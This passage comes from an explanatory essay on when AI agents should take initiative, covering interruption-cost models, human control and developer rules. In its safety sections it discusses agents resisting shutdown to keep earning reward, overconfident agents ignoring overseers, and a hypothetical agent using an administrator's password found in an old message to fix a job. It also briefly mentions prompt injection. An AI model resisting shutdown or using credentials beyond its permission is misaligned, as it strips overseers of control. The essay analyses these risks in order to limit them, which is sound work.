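Someone still has to read the slides, check the invoice and reject the useless suggestions. If each of these tasks takes attention, an agent that produces more work could make the shortage of attention worse.

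Supporters of this view reply that reviewing work takes less time than doing it. A manager can check a prepared invoice in a minute or two but might need twenty to work out which invoice is missing, look up the agreed prices and write it. Supporters also argue that the work doesn't have to be perfect. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, Maes conceded that agents would always make mistakes but said the same was true of handing work to another person. She added, "Delegation is the only way to cope with how much work you have."

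Whether the reply holds depends on what share of proposals are useful. If a review takes four minutes and a useful proposal saves twenty, the manager gains time only when more than one proposal in five is useful. The procedure adapted from *Proactive Agent* proposed something on 1,173 turns and anticipated 32 needs, or about one for every 37 proposals. At that rate, doing a task would have to take 37 times as long as reviewing a proposal for the user to break even. Some of those proposals may have been useful in ways the test did not count, and one recovered invoice for a large order could make up for many wasted minutes, but making frequent proposals is clearly not enough.

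The reply also fails when checking means repeating the work. To confirm that a customer has paid a disputed invoice, the manager may have to go through the same bank records as the agent, and a confident summary makes it tempting to skip this. Links to the evidence, such as those ProAct stores, help if they lead straight to the relevant payment. They help less when the agent has missed a record, because they lead only to the records it used.

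The manager also saves no time when an agent does work that nobody would otherwise have done. An agent can produce 40 analyses of customer behavior overnight, and even if each is quick to read, reading them all can take the manager an hour or more. ProAct's value test is meant to screen out such material, but the system grades its own proposals. In three of the 40 fields, including negotiation and school transport, conversations took longer with ProAct than without it. Hu and colleagues attribute a worse result in a museum scenario to low-value searches. They recommend that real products include user controls and limits on how often the agent may volunteer something.

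Tennenhouse would have the manager stop reviewing each item and supervise the system as a whole, as in the last row of the manager's table. That removes most of the review work, but three in four results then take effect without anyone looking at them. A manager might accept this for merging duplicate contacts, where mistakes can be found and undone later, but not for sending credit notes. Tennenhouse recognized that authorizing computers to make decisions for people would raise questions of delegation, safety and accountability, but he left them outside the scope of his article.

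## The view that initiative must be weighed against the cost of interruption

Unrequested help takes a person's attention even when it is useful, so an agent can weigh the likely benefit against the interruption before offering any. Eric Horvitz turned this comparison into a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Researchers at the time disagreed about whether software should take over tasks, as Maes wanted, or give people better tools for doing the tasks themselves. Horvitz wanted the user and the software to contribute to the same job, each where it made sense, an approach he called mixed initiative.

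Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. His team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

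### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability, given what the agent has observed, that the person has the goal the agent would serve. The agent can act or do nothing, and the person may or may not want the help, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is

*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

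and the expected utility of doing nothing is

*p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted).

Call *G* the gain from acting when the person wants help, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Call *L* the loss from acting when the person doesn't, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting has the higher expected utility when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which rearranges to

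*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters. Doubling every utility leaves the threshold where it was.

Suppose the accounts agent at the wholesale firm has found the unanswered complaint and could put a draft reply on the manager's screen. The manager may want one, or may already have phoned the customer. Say the draft is worth 10 points if the manager wants it and −5 if not, because the manager has to read it and see that it is unnecessary. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases. Then *G* is 10, *L* is 5, and the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3.

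These figures don't account for what the manager was doing at the time. If the draft appears while the manager is finishing Friday's report, the interruption might subtract 3 points. Acting is then worth 7 points if the draft is welcome and −8 if it isn't, and the threshold rises to 8/15, just over half. An agent that put the probability of a welcome at 40% would show the draft on a quiet morning but hold it back while the manager was finishing the report.

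The agent could also ask whether anyone has answered the customer. With the original figures for acting, suppose asking is worth 6 if the manager wants a reply and −1 if not. The 6 is lower than the 10 for acting because the manager has to answer first and gets the draft later. Asking beats doing nothing when 6*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/7. Acting beats asking when 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 6*p* − (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2. So the agent should do nothing when *p* is below 1/7, ask when it is between 1/7 and 1/2, and act when it is above 1/2.

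| Probability that the manager wants a reply | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.3 | −3.5 | Do nothing |
| 40% | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Ask |
| 70% | 0 | 3.9 | 5.5 | Act |

At 40%, asking is better than showing the draft, which is what an agent that couldn't ask would do. This advantage depends on a small penalty for interrupting the manager and on what the agent would do differently after the answer. If the penalty for each question were a point and a half higher, asking would never be the best choice with these figures.

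The rule can also make an agent more willing to act. If dismissing an unwanted draft lost the manager only 1 point instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 1/11, and the agent could offer drafts on fairly weak evidence. Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles similarly make a wrong guess less harmful. If a user ignored LookOut's offer, it apologized and disappeared. When it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the rest to the user, which Horvitz describes as "doing less" but doing it correctly. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users needed time to read them. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

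In their 2007 paper on assistive agents, Myers and Yorke-Smith state similar concerns as principles rather than as a formula. They say proactive help should be valuable, unobtrusive and safe, among other things. A designer can include value in *G* and safety in *L*, and treat obtrusiveness as an interruption cost. But Myers and Yorke-Smith also want the user to understand and control what the assistant does, which the threshold doesn't account for. An agent could exceed the threshold every time without the manager knowing why a draft had appeared.

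### Lumière and the Office Assistant

LookOut dealt with one kind of goal, but an earlier Microsoft Research project, Lumière, covered many more and had to infer them from what people did in Excel. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described it in *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 conference paper.

Before building the software, the researchers tested whether human experts could do the job. Users worked on spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was watching them, while experts in another room followed their screens and typed the advice. The experts could often identify what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Their mistakes were harmful because users took even irrelevant advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and gave more of the same advice. With practice, they became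 more conservative and began to phrase advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x").

The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It calculated how likely each one was from signs such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause or an undone command. It separately estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When that probability exceeded a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared. The user could keep typing, and the window closed with an apology if ignored. In *Lumiere Project*, an overview on his website, Horvitz describes a slider in the window that worked as a "volume control" for interruptions, from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

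Microsoft based the Office Assistant, which it released with Office 97, on this research but left out much of it.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals per program |
| User's skill | Stored profile, updated over time | Ignored |
| Evidence from behavior | Combinations of actions over time | A few recent, simple actions |
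| User's typed question | Combined with evidence from actions | Analyzed separately |
| Unprompted help | When its estimated probability exceeds the user's threshold | When separate, fairly simple rules call for a tip |

The last difference matters most for the view that agents should weigh interruptions. Lumière's inference ran only when a user asked for help. The animated character, which many people remember as the paperclip Clippy, also offered unprompted tips, without estimating whether the user wanted one or how disruptive it would be. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan, because they expected the tips to distract people.

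Clippy, often cited as proof that users dislike proactive help, is better evidence against unprompted tips from fixed rules, since the product never used the threshold that Horvitz recommends. It isn't evidence for the threshold either, because Horvitz was defending his own design and Office 97 users had no chance to compare the threshold with the fixed rules.

### Putting a price on interruption

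The threshold is only as good as the numbers in it, and the interruption cost changes from minute to minute. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), measured it by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given interruption in a given state. Their software then estimated which state the person was in and averaged the costs:

expected cost = sum over states of (probability of the state × cost of the interruption in that state).

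If a phone call would cost $4 when the manager is concentrating and 50 cents when the manager is free, and there is a 60% chance that the manager is concentrating and a 40% chance that the manager is free, the expected cost of the call is $2.60. The cost also depends on how the message arrives. In one example from an earlier system, a phone call had the highest expected cost of six kinds of alert, and a small, silent window had the lowest.

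To train their models, Horvitz and Apacible recorded office workers for five hours each. The workers then watched the video and marked the cost of interruption in each period as low, medium or high. Using computer activity, calendar entries, sound and a camera, a model identified the right level 73% of the time for one worker and 64% for another. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time.

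These results probably overstate how well the models performed. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second slices and picked 15% at random for testing. The first worker's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so most test slices came within seconds of training slices with the same label. Testing the models on recordings from a new working day would have been harder.

Predictions for a new person were less accurate. When Horvitz and Apacible applied each worker's model to the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, which was worse than always guessing the most common level. A combined model, trained on both workers and a third, reached 55% and 66%. For the first worker, that was hardly better than always guessing the most common level, even though the training data included some of that worker's own recordings.

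Personal models therefore need data from each user. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) collected labels during the working day. A small window appeared at intervals, with the sound of a harp, and the user clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy". After several weeks, models for four people at Microsoft were right between 70% and 87% of the time. The two people with the most labeled cases had the most accurate models. The paper doesn't report how often each person was busy, so it is unclear how much better the models were than always guessing the same answer. The prompts were also interruptions themselves, and the participants found them somewhat annoying.

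For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four senior administrators at their university. About twice an hour, a computer prompted the administrators to rate their interruptibility from 1 ("highly interruptible") to 5 ("highly non-interruptible"). Of the 672 ratings, 32% were fives, including 54 cases in which the administrator heard the prompt but didn't answer.

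Forty other people then watched 15- or 30-second clips from just before the ratings and guessed what the administrator had said. They chose the right number 30.7% of the time, against 29.4% for always guessing five. When Fogarty and colleagues checked only whether guesses separated fives from other ratings, accuracy was 76.9%, against 70.6% for a constant guess. Half of all guesses rated the administrator as more interruptible than the administrator had reported, and only 19% as less. A developer who sets interruption costs for users may well underestimate them in the same way.

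A statistical model separated fives from other ratings with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68% for a constant guess on the full set of ratings. Its inputs came from people who went through the recordings and noted things a sensor could plausibly detect, such as whether the door was open or a guest was sitting down, rather than from real sensors. The 30 most informative single measurements all concerned talking or telephone use. An agent that sees only email and files would miss them, though it might not need them. A typical laptop without extra sensors can identify these moments significantly better than human observers, according to the abstract of a talk that Microsoft hosted. Fogarty and colleagues acknowledge that four people in similar jobs are too few to show whether their result holds for other office workers.

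### Waiting for a break in the work

Instead of interrupting now or staying silent, an agent can wait for a better moment, as long as the help keeps most of its value. Suppose the manager will finish a section of the report within the hour. By then a draft reply is worth 8 instead of 10, but the interruption subtracts half a point instead of 3. With a 50% chance that the manager wants the draft, showing it now has an expected value of −0.5, while showing it after the section has an expected value of +1.

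Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, tested whether the structure of a task could reveal good moments to interrupt someone. They modeled several tasks as a series of steps and estimated the mental workload at the boundaries between steps. Then they interrupted people at the boundaries with the lowest workload, at those with the highest, or at random. People interrupted at low-workload boundaries returned to their task sooner and felt less annoyed.

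Iqbal and Bailey knew the task in advance in that experiment, but an agent at the wholesale firm would have to detect the breaks itself. In their 2008 study, statistical models detected breaks reasonably well but struggled to tell different types apart, such as a pause between small steps and the end of a larger piece of work. Holding notifications until a break reduced frustration, and people responded to them faster than to notifications that arrived immediately. The best type of break depended on how relevant the notification was to the current task. A message about the report could reasonably appear between two of its paragraphs, while one about something else should wait until the manager puts the report aside.

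Breaks don't make interruptions harmless, and a firm may not notice the damage. Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke compared interrupted and uninterrupted office work in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008). People finished their tasks faster when interrupted, with no loss of quality, but they made up the time by working harder and reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. If the wholesale firm measured only output, it would conclude that interruptions are harmless or even helpful. An agent that learned from the same figures how much harm interruptions do would interrupt far too often.

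### The cost term in recent agents

Tao An, in *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), surveys research on when always-on assistants should intervene. An's decision rule, which is close to Horvitz's, is that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. By An's account, two groups of researchers have worked on this almost without citing each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers modeled interruption cost carefully but had no software that could do much for the user. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have rediscovered only parts of the cost. One system accounts for false alarms, another for mental load, another for breaches of social norms, and another for computing, and An found no work that combines them.

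*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to the older approach. Before starting slower reasoning that takes more computation, its agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and to accept it. The paper uses the same costs in training and testing, and it reports both false alarms and the computation spent on slow reasoning, which covers two of the fragments on An's list.

Hu and colleagues' ProAct weighs burden against value, but its lenient default settings allow interruptions that Horvitz's rule would forbid. Bui and Evangelopoulos audited five coding products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and found that none timed its interventions by observing what the developer was doing. For wearable assistants, the survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) still lists balancing expected utility against interruption cost as future work.

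*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that a message in a group chat draws the attention of several people at once, an added burden that the early research on individual office workers did not cover. If the accounts agent posts its draft in a channel with five readers and each loses 3 points, the total loss is 15, more than the draft is worth to the manager who wanted it.

Horvitz has returned to the timing problem with current models. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, tested whether models could detect from a headset camera and other data when a person had finished one step of a physical task, such as binding a notebook. A system that could do this could give the next instruction without waiting for a request. The researchers measured how much time each model would save, as a share of the greatest possible saving, and penalized early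 instructions strictly because they can cause mistakes, while late ones waste time. One wrong prediction among hundreds of video frames could ruin the task but would hardly affect an ordinary accuracy score. No combination of model and prompt was clearly the best, and the researchers concluded that the models had to improve a great deal before tests with users would be informative.

### Unknown utilities

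The main objection to Horvitz's rule is that nobody knows the utilities, which differ from person to person, and small errors in them can reverse a decision. In the draft-reply example, an unwanted draft lost the manager 5 points. If the true loss were 2.5, the threshold would be 1/5, and if it were 10, the threshold would be 1/2. An agent that saw a 40% chance that the manager wanted the draft would be right to show it in the first case and wrong in the second.

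An agent's developer also cannot measure interruption costs once and reuse them for everyone. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) compared a program manager with a software developer. The two spent similar shares of their time in a high-cost state (20% and 29%), but these periods averaged 21 seconds for the manager and 202 seconds for the software developer. An agent that waited half a minute would often find the manager free and the software developer still concentrating. Asking people to put a dollar amount on interruptions also makes their answers depend partly on income. A well-paid director may offer more than an assistant to avoid the same phone call, even if it disrupts the assistant's work more.

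Horvitz answers that people can set the threshold directly, as they could in LookOut, but that any threshold still implies an assumption about utilities. This is a good reply to anyone who would drop the calculation altogether, because the behavior of an agent built without it still implies such an assumption. An agent that reports everything it finds behaves as if interruptions did no harm, and one that never speaks unless asked behaves as if their harm always outweighed the benefit of its help.

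A slider is still crude, because the manager may want frequent messages about unpaid invoices and none about duplicate contacts. An agent could learn finer distinctions from which suggestions the manager accepts or dismisses. But users in the Lumière experiments followed poor advice because it was on the screen, and an agent that learned from such reactions would become more confident in its mistakes.

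An thinks better evaluation has to come first. Researchers who develop health apps can randomize whether the app sends a prompt at a given moment and then check a validated short-term outcome, such as how far the user walks in the next half hour. Assistants with broader jobs have no comparable outcome. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit interruption cost and has tested its automated scoring on 131.5 hours of labels. The scores separated the policies An compared, but only people can say whether they would want the better-scoring one. The wholesale firm could run its own trial by delaying half of the agent's drafts at random. It would first have to choose whether to measure how quickly customers get a reply or how stressed the manager is by evening, and the results from Mark and her co-authors suggest that the two measures could give opposite results.

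## The view that people should keep choosing the work

Horvitz's rule covers when an agent should offer help, but it leaves the agent to decide what to work on. Some researchers and companies object to letting the agent decide, however well it times its offers, for two independent reasons. The first is that someone has to control the work and answer for it, even if agents never do anything dangerous. The second is that an agent that finds its own work is practicing what it would need to pursue goals nobody gave it.

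### Seeing the work and answering for it

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes at two conferences in early 1997, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. He wanted people to understand what was on the screen and predict what the software would do, so that they would be willing to answer for the results. Instead of agents, he favored direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want and every action is fast, small and reversible.

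Shneiderman also answered the claim that people need agents to find work they have overlooked. His laboratory had plotted 4,700 young offenders' cases on one screen, with each person's age on one axis and the days until a decision on their treatment on the other. The rules allowed 25 days. The plot showed far more cases above that limit than the officials had expected, and some odd lines that turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person can see in a tenth of a second. At the wholesale firm, a chart of deliveries against invoices would likewise show the manager the missing invoice without an agent.

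Maes replied that people don't want to do some kinds of work. She wouldn't repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for it. She accepted that not doing the repair herself meant never learning about cars and giving up control over the details, but she insisted that users "must never feel out of control". She also thought she and Shneiderman were discussing different problems. His users were professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people using the web, which changed constantly and had no structure to plot.

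By that division, the firm's accounts are mostly on Shneiderman's side, since invoices and payments fit in a table and the manager works with them every day. The customer's complaint and the meeting minutes are closer to Maes's side. One of her examples also gave the agent less freedom than an open-ended mandate does, because a person chose the task, the limits and the end date. In Kasbah, a marketplace her group was testing, a user might tell an agent to sell a particular CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9, and the agent would then negotiate.

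Language models have weakened Shneiderman's point about the eye, because a model can notice patterns that no programmer anticipated. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. As an example, he described lending his autofocus camera to a colleague during a debate. Almost every picture was out of focus, because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the center. Shneiderman blamed himself for poor instructions, the colleague as the user, and possibly the manufacturer for poor feedback. If the accounts agent credits the wrong customer, the firm could divide the blame in the same way among the manager who wrote the mandate, the colleague who approved the credit note and the company that sold the agent, even though none of them decided that this customer needed a credit note.

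Managers already answer for employees who find their own work, but those employees share the responsibility because they can explain a decision, lose a bonus or be dismissed. An agent can produce an explanation but bears no consequences, so all the responsibility falls on people who chose less of the work than they would have by assigning it themselves. Shneiderman rejected the comparison altogether because he thought relations between people were a poor model for designing software. But he conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight, saying that an engine can set its own speed according to the temperature, the gas mixture and other factors, as long as the car still does what the driver expects.

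Requiring approval before the agent acts gives people back only part of their control over what it works on. Suppose the agent reads 40 messages overnight and brings three to the manager. The manager can refuse all three but has no say over the other 37 without reading them, so the agent has in effect set the agenda. A manager who wants to keep choosing the work needs to see at least a list of what the agent left out, and reading a long enough list takes up all the attention the agent was meant to save.

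### Limits that hold even when the task fails

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face extend the argument about control to modern agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much a model's output determines what the program does next, from no influence to writing and running new code, and argue that risks to people grow as people give up control. They cite, among other examples, a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They recommend agents that remain partly under human control.

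Their conclusion is narrower than the view that people should choose the work. By "fully autonomous" they mean an agent that can write and run code beyond the constraints people have set. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses the term for AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The accounts agent might write a program to compare deliveries with invoices, run it within its permissions, and report what it found. It would then have found a task for itself without being fully autonomous in either sense.

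Microsoft has put this concern for control into draft rules for its own models. It opened the draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for six weeks of public consultation on September 14. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The code follows from the aim he had set out in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, of very capable AI that stays "within limits" and does not have a high degree of autonomy.

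Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, goes through the main clauses. The code ranks first, the deploying organization's policies second, and the user's preferences third. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. If it can complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail. Suppose the accounts agent could restart the failed payment job only by hiding the repair from the firm's auditors. Under the draft, it would have to leave the job broken, even if that meant more mistaken reminders the next morning.

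Two other clauses matter more for an agent with an open-ended mandate. The first requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, past which the model may not continue or restart without new authorization. A mandate to keep the accounts in order has no natural end, so the manager would have to supply one, perhaps by renewing the mandate each quarter. Under the second, file content, web pages, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. Hennis reads this as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, but it also affects task discovery. The minutes that mention Friday's report are file content. The agent may learn from them that a report is due, but its authority to write one has to come from the mandate or from a person.

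The draft therefore allows an agent to look for work, provided that people set the limits. How much it will change is uncertain. Microsoft doesn't yet use it in training, and plans to revise it toward the end of the year and use the new version to guide development "in 2027 and beyond" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code covers only Microsoft's MAI models, so it doesn't apply when a firm uses another company's model through a Microsoft product. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of what the vendor intends and not as a control, because publishing a document can't ensure that people actually exercise the oversight it describes.

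### From initiative to autonomous goal pursuit

The safety argument is about what agents may become if developers train them to find their own work. It has four steps:

1. An agent with an open-ended mandate has to work out its own subgoals, because nobody lists them.
2. The same few means help with many different subgoals. They include access to more systems, more resources and staying in operation.
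3. Training that rewards an agent for finishing work nobody assigned also rewards it for adopting subgoals of this kind.
4. So initiative at work and the pursuit of goals that nobody gave the agent use the same machinery, and training that improves one may improve the other.

Step 1 is correct, but it applies to nearly every useful agent. To correct forty contact details, an agent has to form the subgoal of finding each customer's current address. An open-ended mandate leads to more subgoals, including more that nobody sees, but they still serve a goal the manager set. The agent that investigates the payment job has chosen a task, but nothing in this step implies that it has a goal of its own.

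Step 2 comes from *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Unless its designers took care to prevent it, an intelligent system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. The paper's best-known example is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, since it can't win games while it is off. For the accounts agent, an administrator's password would be a useful resource because it would help with the complaint, the report and the payment job.

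A skeptical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), points out that the argument assumes the goal always justifies the means for a goal-seeking system. That would be true of a system that valued only winning at chess. Language models, however, learn from a great deal of human writing about which means are acceptable and are then trained to respect limits, although neither guarantees that they will. The goal also matters. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists exceptions such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

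An open-ended mandate strengthens one part of step 2. An agent whose job is to write one report loses nothing by its own measure if it is shut down after delivery. Suppose another agent is responsible for a company's accounts for a quarter of thirteen weeks, and each week of orderly accounts is worth 10 points to it. If it is shut down after the first week, it loses 120 points. An agent that maximized those points would have a reason to avoid shutdown that the report writer lacks, even though its goal is just as harmless. Agreeing on an end date would reduce that reason, and so would counting only the work a person still wants done.

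Step 3 depends on how developers grade the agent. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. In one training attempt at the payment job, the agent might report the fault to the IT team and wait. In another, it might find an administrator's password in an old message and repair the job itself. If the grader checks only whether the job ran that night, it rewards only the second attempt. A grader that rewards the report and penalizes the use of the password would teach the opposite. Developers can therefore break the link in step 3, but they would have to anticipate the shortcuts and detect them in the record of each attempt. The cases in which agents used other people's credentials to finish a legitimate job suggest that developers have not always managed this.

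That leaves step 4, where the distinction between choosing tasks and choosing goals is most useful. Whoever sets the goal, the agent compares the world with it, finds a gap, chooses a task that would close the gap and plans how to do it. But an agent can be very good at this and still do it only for goals that people give it. Luck and colleagues would also look for a motivation that produces new goals, and the four steps don't supply one.

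The distinction gives less protection when the agent has to interpret a goal as vague as "in order" for itself. Over hundreds of runs, a subgoal such as getting invoices paid could become its main goal, which is one form of goal drift, even if no single choice looked like the choice of a new goal. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that initiative makes autonomous goal pursuit easier, but weaker reason to expect that initiative causes it. The argument also supports some restrictions better than others. Limits on access, spending and running time directly address the danger in step 2, which comes from the means. Forbidding the agent to notice a missing invoice does little to reduce that danger.

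### When deferring pays

One reply to the safety argument is to build agents that benefit from letting people overrule them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analyzes this idea. In its model, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

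Suppose the accounts agent is considering a credit note. The note is worth +10 if the customer really is owed the money and −10 if not, and the agent puts the probability that it is owed at 0.6. Doing nothing is worth 0. Issuing the note has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the agent asks a manager who knows the answer, the manager allows the good note and stops the bad one. The expected value is then

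0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent gains 4 points by deferring, because the manager removes the 40% chance of losing 10. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, acting is worth the average of *U*, while deferring is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. The second average is never lower than the first, so an agent of this kind would have no reason to disable its off switch.

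The result weakens if the manager can be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the note is good, and suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the note is good or bad. With these stakes, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the manager is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be if it acted.

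| Agent's confidence that the note is good | Act | Defer to a manager who is never wrong | Defer to a manager who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

In the last row, an agent that cares only about the result does better by ignoring a manager who makes mistakes. That may be fine if its 95% estimate is accurate. If the agent is overconfident, it stops deferring in the cases where someone should stop it. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an agent with a mistaken model of people's preferences can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. An agent also has less reason to consult a person the more it has already learned from them.

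Interruptions also limit the result. In the first example, deferring is worth 6 points minus the manager's loss from being asked, so it stops being worthwhile when that loss exceeds 4 points. The manager must also be informed, because someone who sees only the agent's confident summary of the bank records may approve nearly everything, and then deferring adds little beyond delay. Finally, the game begins after the agent has chosen an action, so the manager can stop only what the agent proposes, and deferring doesn't help with complaints the agent never mentioned.

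The game also assumes that the agent wants what the person wants, which current training methods don't guarantee for a language model. The mathematics describes an incentive that developers would like to create, but doesn't show that today's agents have it.

### A system that answers questions but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning machine learning researcher, and his colleagues would avoid the problem by building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025) proposes a system with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty. The system would give the probability that a statement is true and have no preference about what people do with the answer.

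At the wholesale firm, the manager could ask the system how likely it is that the customer paid the disputed invoice, and get an answer of 92% along with the competing explanations. The system wouldn't look for the missing invoice, or for other customers with the same problem, unless someone asked. People would therefore keep choosing the work in the strictest sense, and they would also have to do it themselves or give it to something else.

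Bengio and colleagues also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the probability exceeded a set limit. This could let a firm keep an agent that takes the initiative, but safety would then depend on how accurate the estimates are and who sets the limit.

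The separation is also easy to undo. A programmer could write a loop that queries the system for the action most likely to put the accounts in order, carries out that action and repeats. The result would be an agent, even if no part of it had a goal on its own. Scientist AI therefore needs restrictions on its use as well as a particular design. Firms that make money from unattended work would have a reason to relax those restrictions.

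### The developers' rules on initiative

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models act for long periods without supervision and have written rules on how far the models may go. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, who stays within what others have asked for and authorized, points out when a plan looks mistaken, and respects the final decision of the person in charge. Claude may suggest a better way to reach someone's underlying goal, but should not actively do something other than what they requested. It should also avoid taking high-stakes actions on its own if the people it works for have prohibited them or would prohibit them if asked.

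However, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to stop at every doubt. It acknowledges in the constitution that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time in long tasks, and it wants Claude to look for a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make choices that are clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If Claude notices that nobody seems to know a process is still running, it can bring the work to an orderly close or get someone's attention before continuing. An accounts agent that was still tidying notes at three in the morning, long after the forty corrections, would have a reason to stop.

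The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an agreement made in advance. The model should act within a "scope of autonomy" that sets which subgoals it may pursue and which side effects are acceptable, such as how much money it may spend. The scope can include a time at which work stops unless someone renews it, much like Microsoft's stopping condition. The Spec also states that a model should not pursue self-preservation, the avoidance of shutdown, or the accumulation of computing power and credentials as goals in themselves, or appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. Most of these are the means in step 2 of the safety argument.

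For the failed payment job, both sets of rules probably lead the agent to report the fault and leave the IT team's system alone. They differ more when the mandate has a gap. If the manager never mentioned duplicate customer records, an agent following OpenAI's approach would check whether merging them falls within the agreed scope, stated or implied, and ask to extend the scope if it doesn't. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the agent's estimate of what the manager would say. Tang and colleagues warn against treating such an estimate as permission. Anthropic's wording about actions that people "would prohibit if asked" applies the estimate in the safer direction, since the agent can stop if it guesses the manager would object, but a guess that the manager wouldn't mind does not by itself authorize it to act.

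## Can agents find work that nobody assigned to them?

The developers' rules for the failed payment job apply only once an agent has found it. Researchers mostly use invented workplaces to test whether agents can find such problems, because real mailboxes are private and nobody has a complete list of the problems in them.

### Searching, identifying, resolving

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) splits the ability to find unassigned work into three steps: searching a person's documents for an issue, identifying exactly what is wrong, and choosing an action that resolves it. Its benchmark, PROBE, has 1,000 cases. In each one, a model receives about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an invented employee, along with about 25 possible actions, only one of which solves the problem. In one case, a finance manager needs a data extract for a review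 on Monday, but the supplier has sent it in the wrong format and IT has not answered his three-day-old request to convert it. The evidence for this problem is spread across five documents.

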